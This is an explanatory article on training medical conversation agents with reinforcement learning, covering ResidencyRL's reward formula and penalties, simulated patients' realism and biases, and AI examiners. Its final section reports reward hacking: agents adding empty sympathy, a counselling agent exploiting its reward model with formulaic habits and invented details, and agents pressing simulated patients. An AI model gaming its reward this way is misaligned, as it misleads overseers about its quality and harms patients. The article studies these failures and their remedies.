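Liévin and colleagues, whose own system competes with Baichuan's, object that both versions reward pieces of a consultation rather than the whole. They add that neither properly trains the agent to write clinical notes or plan a patient's care. The first objection matters most for questions that prove useful only later in the consultation. For example, asking about a penicillin allergy may not help with the diagnosis but may prevent a dangerous prescription. But rewarding one stage at a time makes it clearer which part of the agent's work earned the reward, and Liévin and colleagues accept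 that dividing the consultation makes training more manageable.

A generated scheme also gives a model more control over the reward, because it uses a model to set the criteria as well as to mark the agent against them. If the scheme for Wendi's case omitted the name of the pill, an agent that never asked for it would lose no marks, even if the marking were perfectly accurate.

### Cases and paperwork in ResidencyRL

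ResidencyRL rewards the whole encounter, including the documents the agent writes afterwards. Most of its cases (49,870) are ordinary online consultations. They cover 81 reasons for seeing a doctor, from sore throats to repeat prescriptions, at five levels of difficulty. In the easiest cases, the patient has one illness with textbook symptoms. The hardest may involve an unreliable patient who has several other conditions and a rare disease that resembles a harmless one.

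Another 5,000 cases train history-taking by hiding a decisive fact, as Wendi's record hides the name of her drug. The fact may concern the patient's lifestyle, a medicine, an exposure or the exact nature of a symptom. For example, a severe headache may look like a migraine until the agent asks how it began and learns that it reached full strength almost at once, which suggests bleeding around the brain. Each record lists the question that reveals the fact and the likely diagnoses before and after the agent learns it.

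The remaining 2,583 cases, called "adversarial", test safety. A patient with a heart attack may play down the symptoms and resist going to hospital. Other cases test whether the agent refuses an unsafe prescription, checks a patient's age or recognizes abuse. There are three levels of difficulty. At the first, the patient gives way after one direct question, while at the third, the patient keeps up the deception for several turns and the agent has to probe persistently and with empathy.

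The developers change the proportions of the three groups for training. History-taking cases rise from 9% of the collection to 15% of the training mixture, while adversarial cases fall from 4% to 2%. The reduction in adversarial cases matters because some of the strictest penalties, including the one for missing a warning sign of serious illness, apply only to them. That penalty therefore does not apply in about 98% of training encounters, although other marks still cover safety.

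The agent has seven tools. One opens the patient's chart, if there is one. The other six submit a main diagnosis, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a level of urgency, a management plan, a plain-language summary for the patient and a clinical note. The note follows the standard SOAP format, which covers what the patient reported, what the doctor observed, the assessment and the plan. A final command ends the encounter. The examiner has to judge the agent's plan from these documents because there is no outcome to check it against.

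### Six dimensions and a list of penalties

The reward combines six dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts any penalties:

reward = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

Before penalties, perfect management is therefore worth 1 point, a perfect diagnosis 0.67, and each of the other dimensions 0.33. Most dimensions have several criteria, and there are 26 in all. The examiner marks nearly all of them from 1 to 5, and the software converts a mark s to (s − 1)/4, so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. It then averages the results within each dimension, giving some criteria more weight than others. In management, overall quality has a weight of 3, urgency and safety 2 each, and investigations, treatment and follow-up 1 each.

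Several of the scales come from earlier work on clinical quality. The nine criteria for documentation, for instance, come from an instrument for assessing doctors' notes. In ResidencyRL, Gemini 3.1 Pro applies the scales, marking groups of related criteria in eight separate calls.

The diagnosis mark is also one of these ratings, and it involves more than checking for the recorded diagnosis. For full marks, the agent needs a well-ordered list that contains the correct diagnosis and every alternative too dangerous to overlook. The correct diagnosis on an incomplete or badly ordered list gets 3 out of 5, which converts to half marks. The examiner must therefore decide which alternatives the agent should have listed, even when the recorded diagnosis is beyond doubt.

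The penalties cover dangerous or dishonest conduct as well as faults in using the software.

| Fault | When it applies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing clinical information (hallucination) | Every case | 2 |
| Recommending a harmful or contraindicated treatment | Every case | 3 |
| Revealing the clinicians' management plan to the patient | Every case | 2 |
| Another safety problem | Every case | 1 |
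| Missing a required screening question | Adversarial cases | 2 |
| Taking an action that the case record forbids | Adversarial cases | 3 |
| Setting the urgency too low | Adversarial cases | 3 |
| Missing a warning sign | Adversarial cases | 3 |
| Sending a faulty command | Every case | 0.5 each time |
| Failing to end the encounter | Every case | 0.5 |
| Talking for too long | Every case | 0.1 at 30 turns, rising to 1 at 40 |

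The examiner decides whether the clinical penalties apply, and the software applies the last three by fixed rules. The penalties cannot total more than 3, so an agent that has already recommended a contraindicated drug loses nothing more by also inventing part of the patient's history.

The penalty for revealing the plan may help explain why the agent ended Wendi's encounter by telling her only that a clinician would see her shortly. In the system's intended use, a clinician takes over from the agent, which is a reason to leave the plan to them. But Wendi's plan included stopping the drug immediately, and the agent could have lost 2 points for telling her to stop it, depending on how the examiner interprets the rule.

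### Marking Wendi's encounter

The marks below are invented but fit the conversation reasonably well. The agent found the drug and planned good care, but it asked the patient little about her daily life and spoke efficiently rather than warmly.

| Dimension | Examiner's marks | Average, from 0 to 1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Management | Urgency 5, investigations 4, treatment 5, follow-up 5, overall quality 4, safety 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
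| History-taking | Social history 3, medicines and past illnesses 5, symptoms 5, exposures 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Communication | Relationship 3, gathering information 4, responding to emotions 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Documentation | 5 on all nine criteria | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Style | Natural questioning 3 (double weight), no repeated questions: pass, ending 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 2.57 |

With no penalties, the reward is 2.57, close to the 2.6 that the best attempt at this case received in the earlier GRPO example.

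If the mark for diagnosis fell from 5 to 1 and the other marks stayed the same, the reward would drop by two thirds of a point to 1.90. In practice, a wrong diagnosis would usually lower the reward further. An agent that diagnosed a food allergy might leave Wendi on lisinopril, which would lower its management marks and could trigger the 3-point penalty for a contraindicated treatment.

A hallucination lowers the reward by 2 points, three times as much as the fall in the diagnosis mark alone. The agent could easily have made this error with Wendi. It asked her in a single message whether she had any allergies and whether anyone in her family had had unexplained swelling, and she replied only that penicillin gave her a rash. If the agent had then written "no family history of swelling" in its note, it would have invented a finding, and its reward would have fallen from 2.57 to 0.57.

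Such a heavy penalty makes sense because a clinician who reads "no family history" will probably not ask again, whereas a doubtful diagnosis is open to review. But the penalty depends on a yes-or-no decision by the examiner, and a mistaken flag lowers the reward as much as a correct one. In the GRPO example, a false hallucination flag on the first attempt would cut its reward from 2.6 to 0.6 and its advantage from +1.09 to −0.65. The advantage of the third attempt, in which the model never learned the name of the pill, would rise from −0.22 to +0.39. Training would then discourage the first attempt, which was the best consultation, and encourage the third.

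Smaller marks can also depend on details of the set-up. The simulated patient is instructed to answer only the first question when a message contains several. When the agent asked Wendi whether she had had such swelling before and whether she took painkillers such as ibuprofen, she answered only the first question, so the agent had to ask about ibuprofen again. A careful examiner would pass this under "no repeated questions", because she had not yet given the information, but a careless one would fail it and deduct 0.08 points.

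The formula also penalizes long encounters. Raising one of the four history-taking marks from 3 to 4 adds about 0.02 points, while each turn between the 30th and the 40th subtracts about 0.09. Once an encounter reaches 30 turns, another question is worthwhile only if it improves several marks or avoids a large penalty. Liévin and colleagues added the per-turn penalty because the agent otherwise tended to work through exhaustive lists of symptoms.

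A dimension's weight sets how much it can contribute to the reward, but its effect on learning depends on how much its marks vary between attempts. In ResidencyRL, the documentation marks reached their ceiling almost immediately and contributed little to learning after that. History-taking had the same weight but began with the lowest marks and improved fastest, mostly in the first 75 training steps.

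### One family of models in every role

In the three systems for which the roles are clearest, the agent and its simulated patient start from the same model.

| System | Agent | Simulated patient | Examiner | Case writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoctorAgent-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed rules, partly based on the patient's answers and refusals | Real consultations, which DeepSeek-V3 cleaned and translated |
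| Doctor-R1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Real consultations from a dataset called KaMed |
| ResidencyRL | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with findings from DDXPlus |

An examiner and an agent from the same model family probably learned from much of the same text by similar methods, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The examiner can correct the agent only where their mistakes differ. If an agent makes a certain error in 10 out of 100 encounters, an examiner that overlooks a random tenth of such errors would let one through, while an examiner that makes the same error would let all ten through.

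Wendi's case shows how this could happen. She had taken lisinopril for two weeks, but this kind of swelling can also begin after months or years on the drug. Suppose Gemini wrongly associated the swelling only with the first few weeks of treatment. The case writer would then produce only patients who had started the drug recently. The agent could learn to dismiss the drug as a cause in anyone who had taken it for years. The examiner would have no case record that contradicted this, so every role would agree and the agent would receive a high reward.

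Liévin and colleagues answer the concern about AI examiners in two ways. Their examiner has the case record, so it does not have to solve the case from the conversation. If the agent settled on a food allergy, an examiner that might have made the same mistake would still find lisinopril in the record. The examiner also marks a few related criteria at a time instead of forming one general impression. Liévin and colleagues cite research in which human examiners agreed more when they marked criteria separately. They argue that separate calls also prevent a warm manner from raising the mark for a drug dose.

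The first part works well against errors about the particular patient, but not against errors in the record itself, which Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote. The synthetic findings from DDXPlus give the record only limited outside support. Doctor-R1's examiner has a more independent reference, the real doctor's reply, but that reply records one doctor's choice, and a different question might have been just as good.

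Separate marking should make the examiner more consistent, but it could still make the same mistake repeatedly. The eight calls run independently, but they all go to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a misconception about blood pressure drugs could affect the marks for diagnosis, treatment and safety. Some of the criteria are also broad. The single mark for diagnosis controls 0.67 points and the mark for the overall quality of the plan controls another 0.30, so these two marks account for almost a third of the maximum reward.

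In Lai and colleagues' comparison on 40 cases, the Qwen examiner showed no obvious favouritism towards their own Qwen-based agent, which had trained on its marks. The examiner gave that agent an average of 3.36 out of 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 3.38, while physicians preferred the Qwen-based agent, giving it 4.30 against about 4.0. These results don't rule out shared medical errors, which could affect the same few cases every time but leave the averages almost unchanged.

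Liévin and colleagues accept that a better examiner alone will not solve this problem. They suggest having the examiner compare attempts directly, or training it alongside the agent, but say outside clinical evidence is still needed to keep the two from converging on "shared blind spots". Using another company's model as the examiner would be an easier but partial check. It could expose errors specific to Gemini, but not those that both companies' models learned from the same medical texts.

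## How simulated patients differ from real ones

Replacing the examiner, even with a doctor, would leave the patient's answers as they were. The argument from a known diagnosis also needs premise 2, that the simulated patient reports the case as a real patient would. That requires four properties, and a simulated patient can have some of them without the others:

- **Fidelity.** The patient's answers agree with the case record. Wendi's did not when she denied her weekend drinks.
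- **Natural language.** The patient sounds like a person, with a person's vocabulary, length of reply and hesitations.
- **Realistic disclosure.** The patient volunteers, withholds and forgets what a person would when asked the same questions.
- **Variation.** A thousand simulated patients differ from one another as much as a thousand people do, and in the same ways.

Anyone with the record and a transcript can check fidelity and get some idea of the language. Disclosure is harder to check because it concerns questions the agent never asked, and variation is harder because it concerns patients who are not in the transcript. Recordings of real consultations are hard to obtain for privacy reasons, so researchers often use actors as the human standard.

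### Long, formal answers

For *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the records and word-for-word conversations of 150 gastroenterology outpatients. They gave each model a patient's record, a personality profile and a doctor's question, then compared its reply with the real patient's. Most models, whatever their size, gave uniform, formal and emotionally flat answers.

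The team also measured BLEU-1, roughly the share of words in a reply that also occur in the reference answer. It was 18% for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 20% for the 72-billion version and 13% for DeepSeek-V3. Low overlap is weak evidence of unrealistic speech, since two patients can describe the same pain in different words. Most of the reference answers are also probably not a patient's own words. To balance the mix of personalities, the team had a language model write about three quarters of the final 591 cases, which experts then checked.

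*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with human actors. Each model received the clinicians' 1,095 questions and remarks from 21 transcripts of respiratory cases, in their original order. Every patient faced the same questions, so differences in the clinician's skill could not affect the comparison. The length of the replies varied most.

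| Who plays the patient | Average words per reply |
|---|---|
| Human actors | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 41.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 89.7 |

Reply length affects what the agent learns, because a 40-word reply has room for facts the agent didn't ask for. Mixtral, which gave the longest replies here, is also one of the models that AgentClinic tried as a patient.

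All ten models used fewer fillers and hesitations than the actors, and their replies stayed closer to the question. On a measure of similarity in meaning between question and reply, the actors scored 0.597 and the models between 0.665 and 0.730. People sometimes answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked. An agent that trains on patients who always stay on the subject gets little practice noticing when this happens and asking again.

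No model came closest to the actors on every measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was one of the two best at matching what the actors said, but it used more words. The actors are an imperfect standard because they were performing a case rather than living with an illness.

Better instructions can correct some of these faults. Liévin and colleagues tell ResidencyRL's simulated patient to keep replies under about 50 words and to raise one concern at a time. A patient with little medical knowledge might mention "the little white heart pill" instead of atenolol 50 mg. The model drafts each reply and checks it against eleven known failures, including excessive cooperation, before answering. Wendi's replies are short, so the instructions seem to work, at least for length.

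### When the patient is hard to understand

A simulated patient can sound natural and still give an unusually clear history. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when the history becomes less clear but the illness stays the same. In its opening example, a 45-year-old woman is having a heart attack. When she describes her symptoms clearly, the agent reaches the diagnosis in six turns. When she remembers dates poorly, knows few medical terms and is somewhat reluctant to share information, the agent misdiagnoses her after 14 turns.

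VeriSim has six such barriers, each with a severity from 0 to 4. They cover memory, health literacy, emotional state, rambling, reluctance to admit to stigmatized behaviour, and fixed beliefs from reading online. The difficulty is that a model with instructions to be confused may invent a symptom. VeriSim therefore checks every reply before the agent sees it:

1. A language model splits the reply into separate medical claims.
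2. The software looks up each claim in an index of medical terms, which also holds facts such as what a drug treats.
3. The language model compares the claims and the search results with the patient's record. If any claim is an invention, the simulated patient has to answer again.

For a patient with high blood pressure and no diabetes, "I take my blood pressure pill" passes and "I take my diabetes pill" does not.

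Mansouri and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 300 cases from DDXPlus and a database of emergency visits, giving each patient two barriers at severities from 1 to 3. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points, and conversations became 34% to 55% longer. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 1.4 times as much accuracy as those with 70 billion or more. These losses are far larger than the four points GPT-4 lost in AgentClinic when patients were told to show a cognitive bias.

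At the higher severities, an agent may fail partly because the patient told it something false. When the team raised both barriers from 0 to 3, the measured change in wording rose from 0.12 to 0.63 and preservation of the record's facts fell from 99.6% to 93.3%, so the check works well but not perfectly.

A physician and a nurse rated the conversations highly for realism. But how much performance drops depends on how much noise the designers add, and a single barrier lowered performance by only 9.7 points. Predicting the drop with real patients would require measuring how common and how severe these barriers are among them. The experiment shows that agents that do well with patients who communicate clearly can do much worse with those who don't. An agent trained only on clear patients gets no reward for learning to reconstruct a muddled timeline.

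### Patients who recover too quickly

The gap between simulated and real patients is easier to see in depression because how a patient talks is part of the illness. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) studied simulated patients built for training counsellors. They ran seven language models in each of two simulation frameworks and had all 14 combinations talk to the same AI counsellor. As the human standard, they used conversations in which actors and crowd workers talked about depression.

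A language model sorted the patients' messages into stages of therapy. In the "problem" stage, the patient repeats the same difficulties with little reflection. In later stages, the patient starts to examine their thoughts and then sees events differently. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still in the problem stage. The simulated patients moved out of it quickly from about the third turn, and by the fourth their messages were becoming much more positive. The pattern held in a second run and with a different AI counsellor.

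Such a patient would make a poor source of reward, because almost any counsellor would do well if the reward depended on the patient's mood at the end. In GRPO, the agent learns nothing from attempts that all earn the same high reward, and any remaining differences in reward might have little to do with good counselling. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier research in which overly cooperative simulated users may have made the tested systems look better than they were.

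Some smaller models came closer to the human conversations than larger ones, and the choice of framework could matter more than the choice of model. Twenty mental health professionals compared simulators in pairs, and their preferences agreed closely with the benchmark's ranking (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82), which supports the use of measurable features such as length and mood. By contrast, Hoang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI judge's scores for simulated patients moved in the opposite direction from experts' ratings, so the problem with AI judges also affects attempts to check simulated patients.

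The simulated patients also resembled one another too closely. Human patients varied widely in how often they repeated words, whereas the simulated ones consistently used a richer vocabulary. Comparing averages can miss this kind of difference. If half of all people answer in five words and half in 25, a simulator that always uses 15 matches the average even though no person gives answers of that length.

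Some experiments remove variation between patients on purpose. The Oxford study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* repeated its human experiment with simulated participants, all played by GPT-4o, who had to assess their own symptoms with help from an AI model. GPT-4o was instructed to work from a written case, use lay language and not invent symptoms. Using one model for every participant made the comparison between AI assistants fair, because each assistant faced the same patients. But members of the public differ in which symptoms they think are worth typing and in how they understand the reply. One model with one set of instructions will reproduce few of those differences, so a good result with simulated participants is weak evidence about how the people who would struggle most would do.

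### Disclosure rules as hidden rewards

ResidencyRL's reward formula does not mention the name of Wendi's blood pressure pill. Her disclosure rule nevertheless makes one particular question very valuable, because she names the drug only if the agent asks for its name or class. In the earlier GRPO example, the attempt that found the name earned 2.6 and the attempt that stopped at "a blood pressure pill" earned 1.4, a difference of 1.2. The average gain from asking the specific question instead of a general one is then

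gain = 1.2 × (chance of learning the name from the specific question − chance of learning it from the general question)

The table applies this to Wendi and to two invented patients.

| Patient | Names the drug after a general question | Names the drug after a specific question | Gain from the specific question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendi | Never | Always | 1.20 |
| A patient who volunteers everything | Always | Always | 0 |
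| A patient who sometimes forgets | 50% of the time | 70% of the time | 0.24 |

Each row has the same illness, marking scheme and examiner. Only the disclosure rule differs, and it changes the value of the question from zero to almost half the maximum reward of 3.

Wendi's strict rule is useful for training because if she volunteered everything, the agent would learn the drug's name in every attempt, and GRPO would have no difference between attempts from which to teach it to ask. Liévin and colleagues based the rule on a real problem, since patients do leave out medicines. But the rule also makes the specific question work every time. The forgetful patient in the table would need a further request, such as to read the label on the packet aloud. Wendi always knows the name, so the agent is never rewarded for making that request in her case.

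Human standardized patients have the same problem. For *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 medical students who had practised with actors. Some felt that the actors released information so predictably that the encounter became a game. One complained that actors "answer too easily or become deliberately vague". In design workshops, the students asked for explicit rules that separate what a doctor would notice from what a doctor has to ask. Jaundice, for example, should be visible at once. An agent can't see the skin of a patient who exists only as text, so the case writer has to decide whether the patient mentions the colour or waits for a question, and that decision changes what the agent needs to learn.

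Rules about the pace of conversation have similar effects. When a message contains several questions, ResidencyRL's simulated patient answers only the first, which should discourage an agent from asking several at once. But oncologists who reviewed 100 of the trained agent's encounters found that it repeatedly did so, and warned that this could overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis.

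The reward may explain why the habit survived. The agent needs another turn to repeat an unanswered question, but the penalty for length starts only at turn 30, and the median encounter reached about 23 turns during training. Before turn 30, asking again risks only a slightly lower mark for style. A frightened real patient might give an incomplete answer or lose track of the questions, but no rule makes the simulated patient do the same.

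### Stereotypes that make shortcuts pay

The case writer also decides which facts go with which kind of person. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes an audit, posted on medRxiv in September 2026, that tested this with simulated patients for medical students. Each conversation was a consultation about PrEP, medication taken to prevent HIV infection. The researchers used a fixed set of questions and ran 20 conversations for each of 216 combinations of six demographic factors, or 4,320 in total.

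Anal sex appeared in the cases of 100% of gay men, 83% of bisexual men and 3% of heterosexual men. The six factors together explained 32% of the variation in overall sexual risk. Orientation nearly determined whether a man's case included anal sex, which leaves a student or an agent little reason to ask about behaviour. An association alone would not be a fault, because sexual behaviour does differ between these groups in reality.

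A calculation shows how this would affect a trained agent. Suppose each question costs 0.03, as in Murphy and Saenz's environment, and overlooking a relevant risk lowers the reward by 0.5. Asking is worthwhile when

chance that the patient has the risk × 0.5 > 0.03

which means when the chance is above 6%. For the heterosexual men in the audit it is 3%, so an agent earns more by assuming that the answer is no. If the true figure in a clinic were 20% (an invented number), skipping the question would cost an average of 0.10 and asking would cost 0.03. The agent would have learned the wrong habit from a reward that was accurate for every simulated patient. Nothing in the marks would reveal the mistake, because the examiner checks the agent against the same stereotyped records.

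The audit also examined the written cases separately from the model's portrayal of the patients. The model wrote women as heavier drinkers in the cases but portrayed them as drinking less when it played them. The two biases cancelled out in the finished conversations, so reading only those would have missed both. They would no longer cancel out if a developer kept the cases but changed the model that plays the patient. The audit is still a preprint, and it covers only one medical scenario, so the percentages may not apply to other conditions.

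*Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a scoping review, also describes large analyses in which model-written teaching cases departed substantially from the real prevalence of diseases and often over-represented stereotyped groups. In one reviewed study, having the model prompt itself changed the patients' ethnic mix but did not make it match the epidemiology. Another study suggested that explicit instructions about inclusivity may help.

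Developers can control part of this by choosing the patients' characteristics outside the model. Liévin and colleagues draw ethnicity and location from US population statistics and age from data on telehealth users. Software also draws each patient's personality, adjusting for age and sex. This gives a sensible mix of people, but Gemini still writes what happens to them, including their habits and illnesses. The automated check for implausible cases could also remove unusual but realistic patients, the ones an agent would need to encounter to unlearn a stereotype.

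### The same students with human and simulated patients

Comparing transcripts shows that simulated patients talk differently from real ones, but not whether a clinician performs differently with them. Yanagita and Uehara (2026) tested this in a randomized crossover trial with 48 fifth-year medical students at Chiba University Hospital in Japan. Each student interviewed a physician playing a patient and a text-based patient running on GPT-4o. The sessions were in random order, at least three days apart, and both used the same cases of depression and appendicitis.

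Two specialists in general medicine rated the interviews. The students averaged 23.9 with the human patient and 22.7 with the simulated one. The difference of 1.24 points, about 0.7 standard deviations, is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Students scored higher with the human patient on history-taking and overall clinical competence.

The trial cannot show which feature of the simulated patient lowered the scores, because students spoke to the human patient but typed to the simulated one, with no facial expressions or tone of voice to go on. The medium may also have affected the ratings, since the human interviews were on video and the others left only a chat log. A third condition, with a human patient typing in the same chat window, would have separated the effect of the medium from that of the model. The result therefore doesn't carry over to an AI agent that always works in text,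 but it does show that a clinician's score can depend on how the patient is presented, even when the cases are identical.

Despite the lower scores, the students reported similar satisfaction and rapport with both patients, and they felt more actively engaged in history-taking with the simulated one (6.2 versus 5.8 on a seven-point scale).

### What clinicians can judge from a transcript

The strongest evidence in favour of simulated patients comes from the board-certified physicians who compared ResidencyRL's trained and untrained agents. They also judged whether the patients were realistic, and 99 of 100 cases passed with both agents. The physicians read complete encounters, so they would probably have noticed glaring faults in the patients' language or behaviour. With one failure in 100, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%, but that would be a good result for a conversation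 of this length.

However, these patients had more human input than the ones used in training. Clinicians designed the cases and first talked through each one with a simulated patient. Those conversations set the patient's history, the order in which the patient revealed information, and the patient's behaviour in later runs. ResidencyRL's 57,000 training cases came from an automated process, and the rating does not cover them.

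A simulated patient can seem realistic and still depart from the case. Liévin and colleagues excluded three of the 100 cases they had sampled for the comparison because of discrepancies in the simulation. If the clinicians rated the same 100 cases for realism, they must have judged at least two of those three realistic. Wendi's "No, nothing else" is also believable to a reader who has not seen her record.

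A transcript also doesn't contain the answers to questions that the agent didn't ask. A physician who reads Wendi's encounter sees a quiet woman who names her pill when asked, but can't tell that she would have withheld the name after any number of general questions. That rule determined what the agent had to learn. A single transcript also can't show how much patients vary. A heterosexual man who reports no anal sex is realistic, and the stereotype appears only when 97% of such men give the same answer.

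Testing disclosure would require putting the same questions, including badly chosen ones, to real and simulated patients with the same condition. Testing variation would require enough patients of each kind to compare the spread of their answers. Liévin and colleagues accept that a gap between simulated and real patients remains. They argue that the realism ratings suggest the simulation is good enough to teach useful skills, but say that examinations with human standardized patients and prospective clinical studies are needed to find out whether those skills carry over to real care.

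## How trained agents exploit the examiner and the patient

Reinforcement learning gives an agent thousands of attempts with the same examiner and the same simulated patient. Training strengthens whatever earns reward with them, including habits that would be useless or tiresome in a clinic. An agent can write replies that the examiner overrates, as Hua and colleagues' agent did with its padded and vague diagnoses. It can also get facts out of the simulated patient by methods that wouldn't work on a real one. A better examiner may fix the first problem but not the second, because a transcript in which the patient reveals everything looks like good history-taking.

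### Sympathy in Doctor-R1

Doctor-R1's examiner scores every turn for empathy, so the agent could raise its reward by adding sympathetic phrases instead of asking better questions. Raising the empathy score from 1 to 4 adds only about 0.05 to a turn's reward, but the agent could gain this on every turn by repeating a phrase such as "this must be worrying". When GRPO compares several otherwise equal attempts, even a difference of 0.05 can determine which one it reinforces.

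Doctor-R1's vetoes stop the agent from making up for an unsafe reply with kind words, but a safe reply that expresses sympathy for the third time keeps its full reward. The version that Lai and colleagues trained with the vetoes averaged 4.39 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 4.19 for the version without them, so there is no sign that the vetoes reduce sympathy. They may improve safety, as the emergency referral score on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 grades instead of the training examiner, was 54.4 with the vetoes and 52.7 without.

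Removing the reward for empathy would prevent this exploit, but at least some of the sympathy is worth having. When Lai and colleagues set the weights for empathy and humility to zero, the HealthBench score for communication fell from 47.2 to 39.4. When five people without medical training compared conversations for empathy, they also preferred Doctor-R1's to those of four other models.

Average scores cannot distinguish effective comfort from padding. On MAQuE, a benchmark with 3,000 simulated patients, Doctor-R1's empathy score rose from 0.88 after five turns to 0.94 after ten, while its diagnostic accuracy rose only from 58% to 60%. Repeated expressions of sympathy could produce this pattern, but so could comforting a worried patient well.

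### A counsellor that learned to please its reward model

A study from the health company Sword Health and its academic partners shows how such habits can spread during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to counsel patients, a task with no diagnosis to check. The reward came from a reward model, a network that gives each reply a single score. It was trained on about 30,000 preferences based on clinical psychologists' annotations, so a higher score means a psychologist would be more likely to prefer the reply.

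The team measured quality separately from the reward using MindEval, a benchmark in which the agent talks to 50 simulated patients for ten turns each and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria. When the agent trained on the reward model alone, its reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but its MindEval score peaked and then fell.

The team's remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies with labels that show which ones scored above their group's average. It looks for a fault that the high-scoring replies share and describes it in a sentence or two. A smaller model then checks every new reply for each fault on the list:

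reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed faults

Suppose a reply with three questions scores 1.2 and a reply with one question scores 0.9. The penalty for asking several questions at once lowers the first score to 0.7, so training now favours the second reply. The software removes a fault from the list once it no longer appears in the sampled replies.

This table compares the two runs. The late scores are averages over steps 150 to 200.

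| Training | Reward model's score, late | MindEval, best point | MindEval, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Reward model with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |

The agent trained with penalties scored lower with the reward model but higher on MindEval than the agent trained without them, as expected if some of the latter's reward came from exploitation. Stopping the run without penalties at its best point would have closed two thirds of the final gap on MindEval, but nothing in the reward showed when to stop.

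By the end of training without penalties, about 60% of the agent's replies in new conversations began with "Okay", up from almost none. More than 90% of its replies contained at least one of the 20 faults that GLM 5.2 had listed in the other run. The agent asked several questions at once, restated at length what the patient had just said, and explained the science behind an exercise before suggesting it.

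In one printed exchange, the counsellor asks what made the patient smile, and the patient describes meeting their wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream. The agent trained without penalties replies by asking what she was like on "that first date", a date the patient never mentioned, and offers a choice of other topics. The agent trained with penalties asks about the ice cream, although it still suggests two possible answers.

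Five of the 20 faults on the list are versions of the same habit, lecturing the patient on why something works or matters, so a single lecture could count as several faults. A second check should have removed these duplicates.

MindEval is separate from the reward, but it also relies on AI judges. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and scored the conversations. When two other models scored the same conversations, the late advantage of the penalties was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2's scoring. The result therefore doesn't depend on GLM 5.2's scoring, but no clinician or real patient scored the conversations.

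About half of the decline without penalties came from the criterion for natural, unformulaic language, which fell from 3.29 to 2.52. Clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. Judged by these scores, the agent's conversational style worsened more than its clinical competence.

### The same habits in longer conversations

Those runs trained the agent on one reply at a time. Baldo and colleagues then trained it on conversations of up to four replies, with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash as the patient and the average score of the replies as the reward. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, even though the reward model now had access to the agent's previous messages and could have detected, for example, that they had also begun with "Okay". With penalties, the MindEval score stayed high.

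GLM 5.2 listed 13 faults in this run, including several questions asked at once, unearned praise, long recaps and a routine closing question about whether there was anything else to discuss. The agent lost 0.5 points per conversation for each fault, no matter how many of its replies contained it. Once it had asked several questions at once in one reply, it could do so again in later replies without losing more points.

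Correcting the reward model did not prevent exploitation either. The team added about 15,000 pairs of replies to the model's training data. Each pair matched a high-scoring reply that had none of the listed faults with a reply that had at least one. Retraining left the model's accuracy on test comparisons almost unchanged, moving it from 78.5% to 78.6%. The next agent exploited the retrained model too, mostly through different faults, including curt sign-offs such as "Night", the opposite of padding.

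*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a similar sequence outside medicine. A model trained to write realistic conversation got higher scores from a small Qwen judge by writing very long replies and asking needless clarifying questions. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other exploits appeared. All of these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training, much as DiagAgent lost first place when GPT-5 replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the judge.

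### Getting answers that a person would not give

In the counselling study, the reward model scored only the agent's replies, so the agent gained nothing directly from what the simulated patient told it. In a diagnostic encounter, every fact the patient reveals can raise the agent's marks for the history, the diagnosis and the plan. DoctorAgent-RL also gives the agent a point for each question the patient answers, so the agent can increase its reward by asking easy questions.

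If a simulated patient eventually gives in, as in ResidencyRL's hardest safety cases, the agent can gain reward by persisting. The patient's instructions for this behaviour stay fixed throughout the encounter. The encounter continues until the agent ends it or the patient has had 60 turns, so an irritated patient cannot leave early.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 30% chance of getting a true answer each time it asks an unwelcome question. If patients never leave, an agent that asks up to five times gets a true answer from 83% of them. If each refusal also carries a 20% chance that the patient ends the conversation, the agent gets a true answer from only 64%, and 30% leave without giving one. Some of those who leave may need urgent treatment, and the agent would not have had the chance to advise them to get it.

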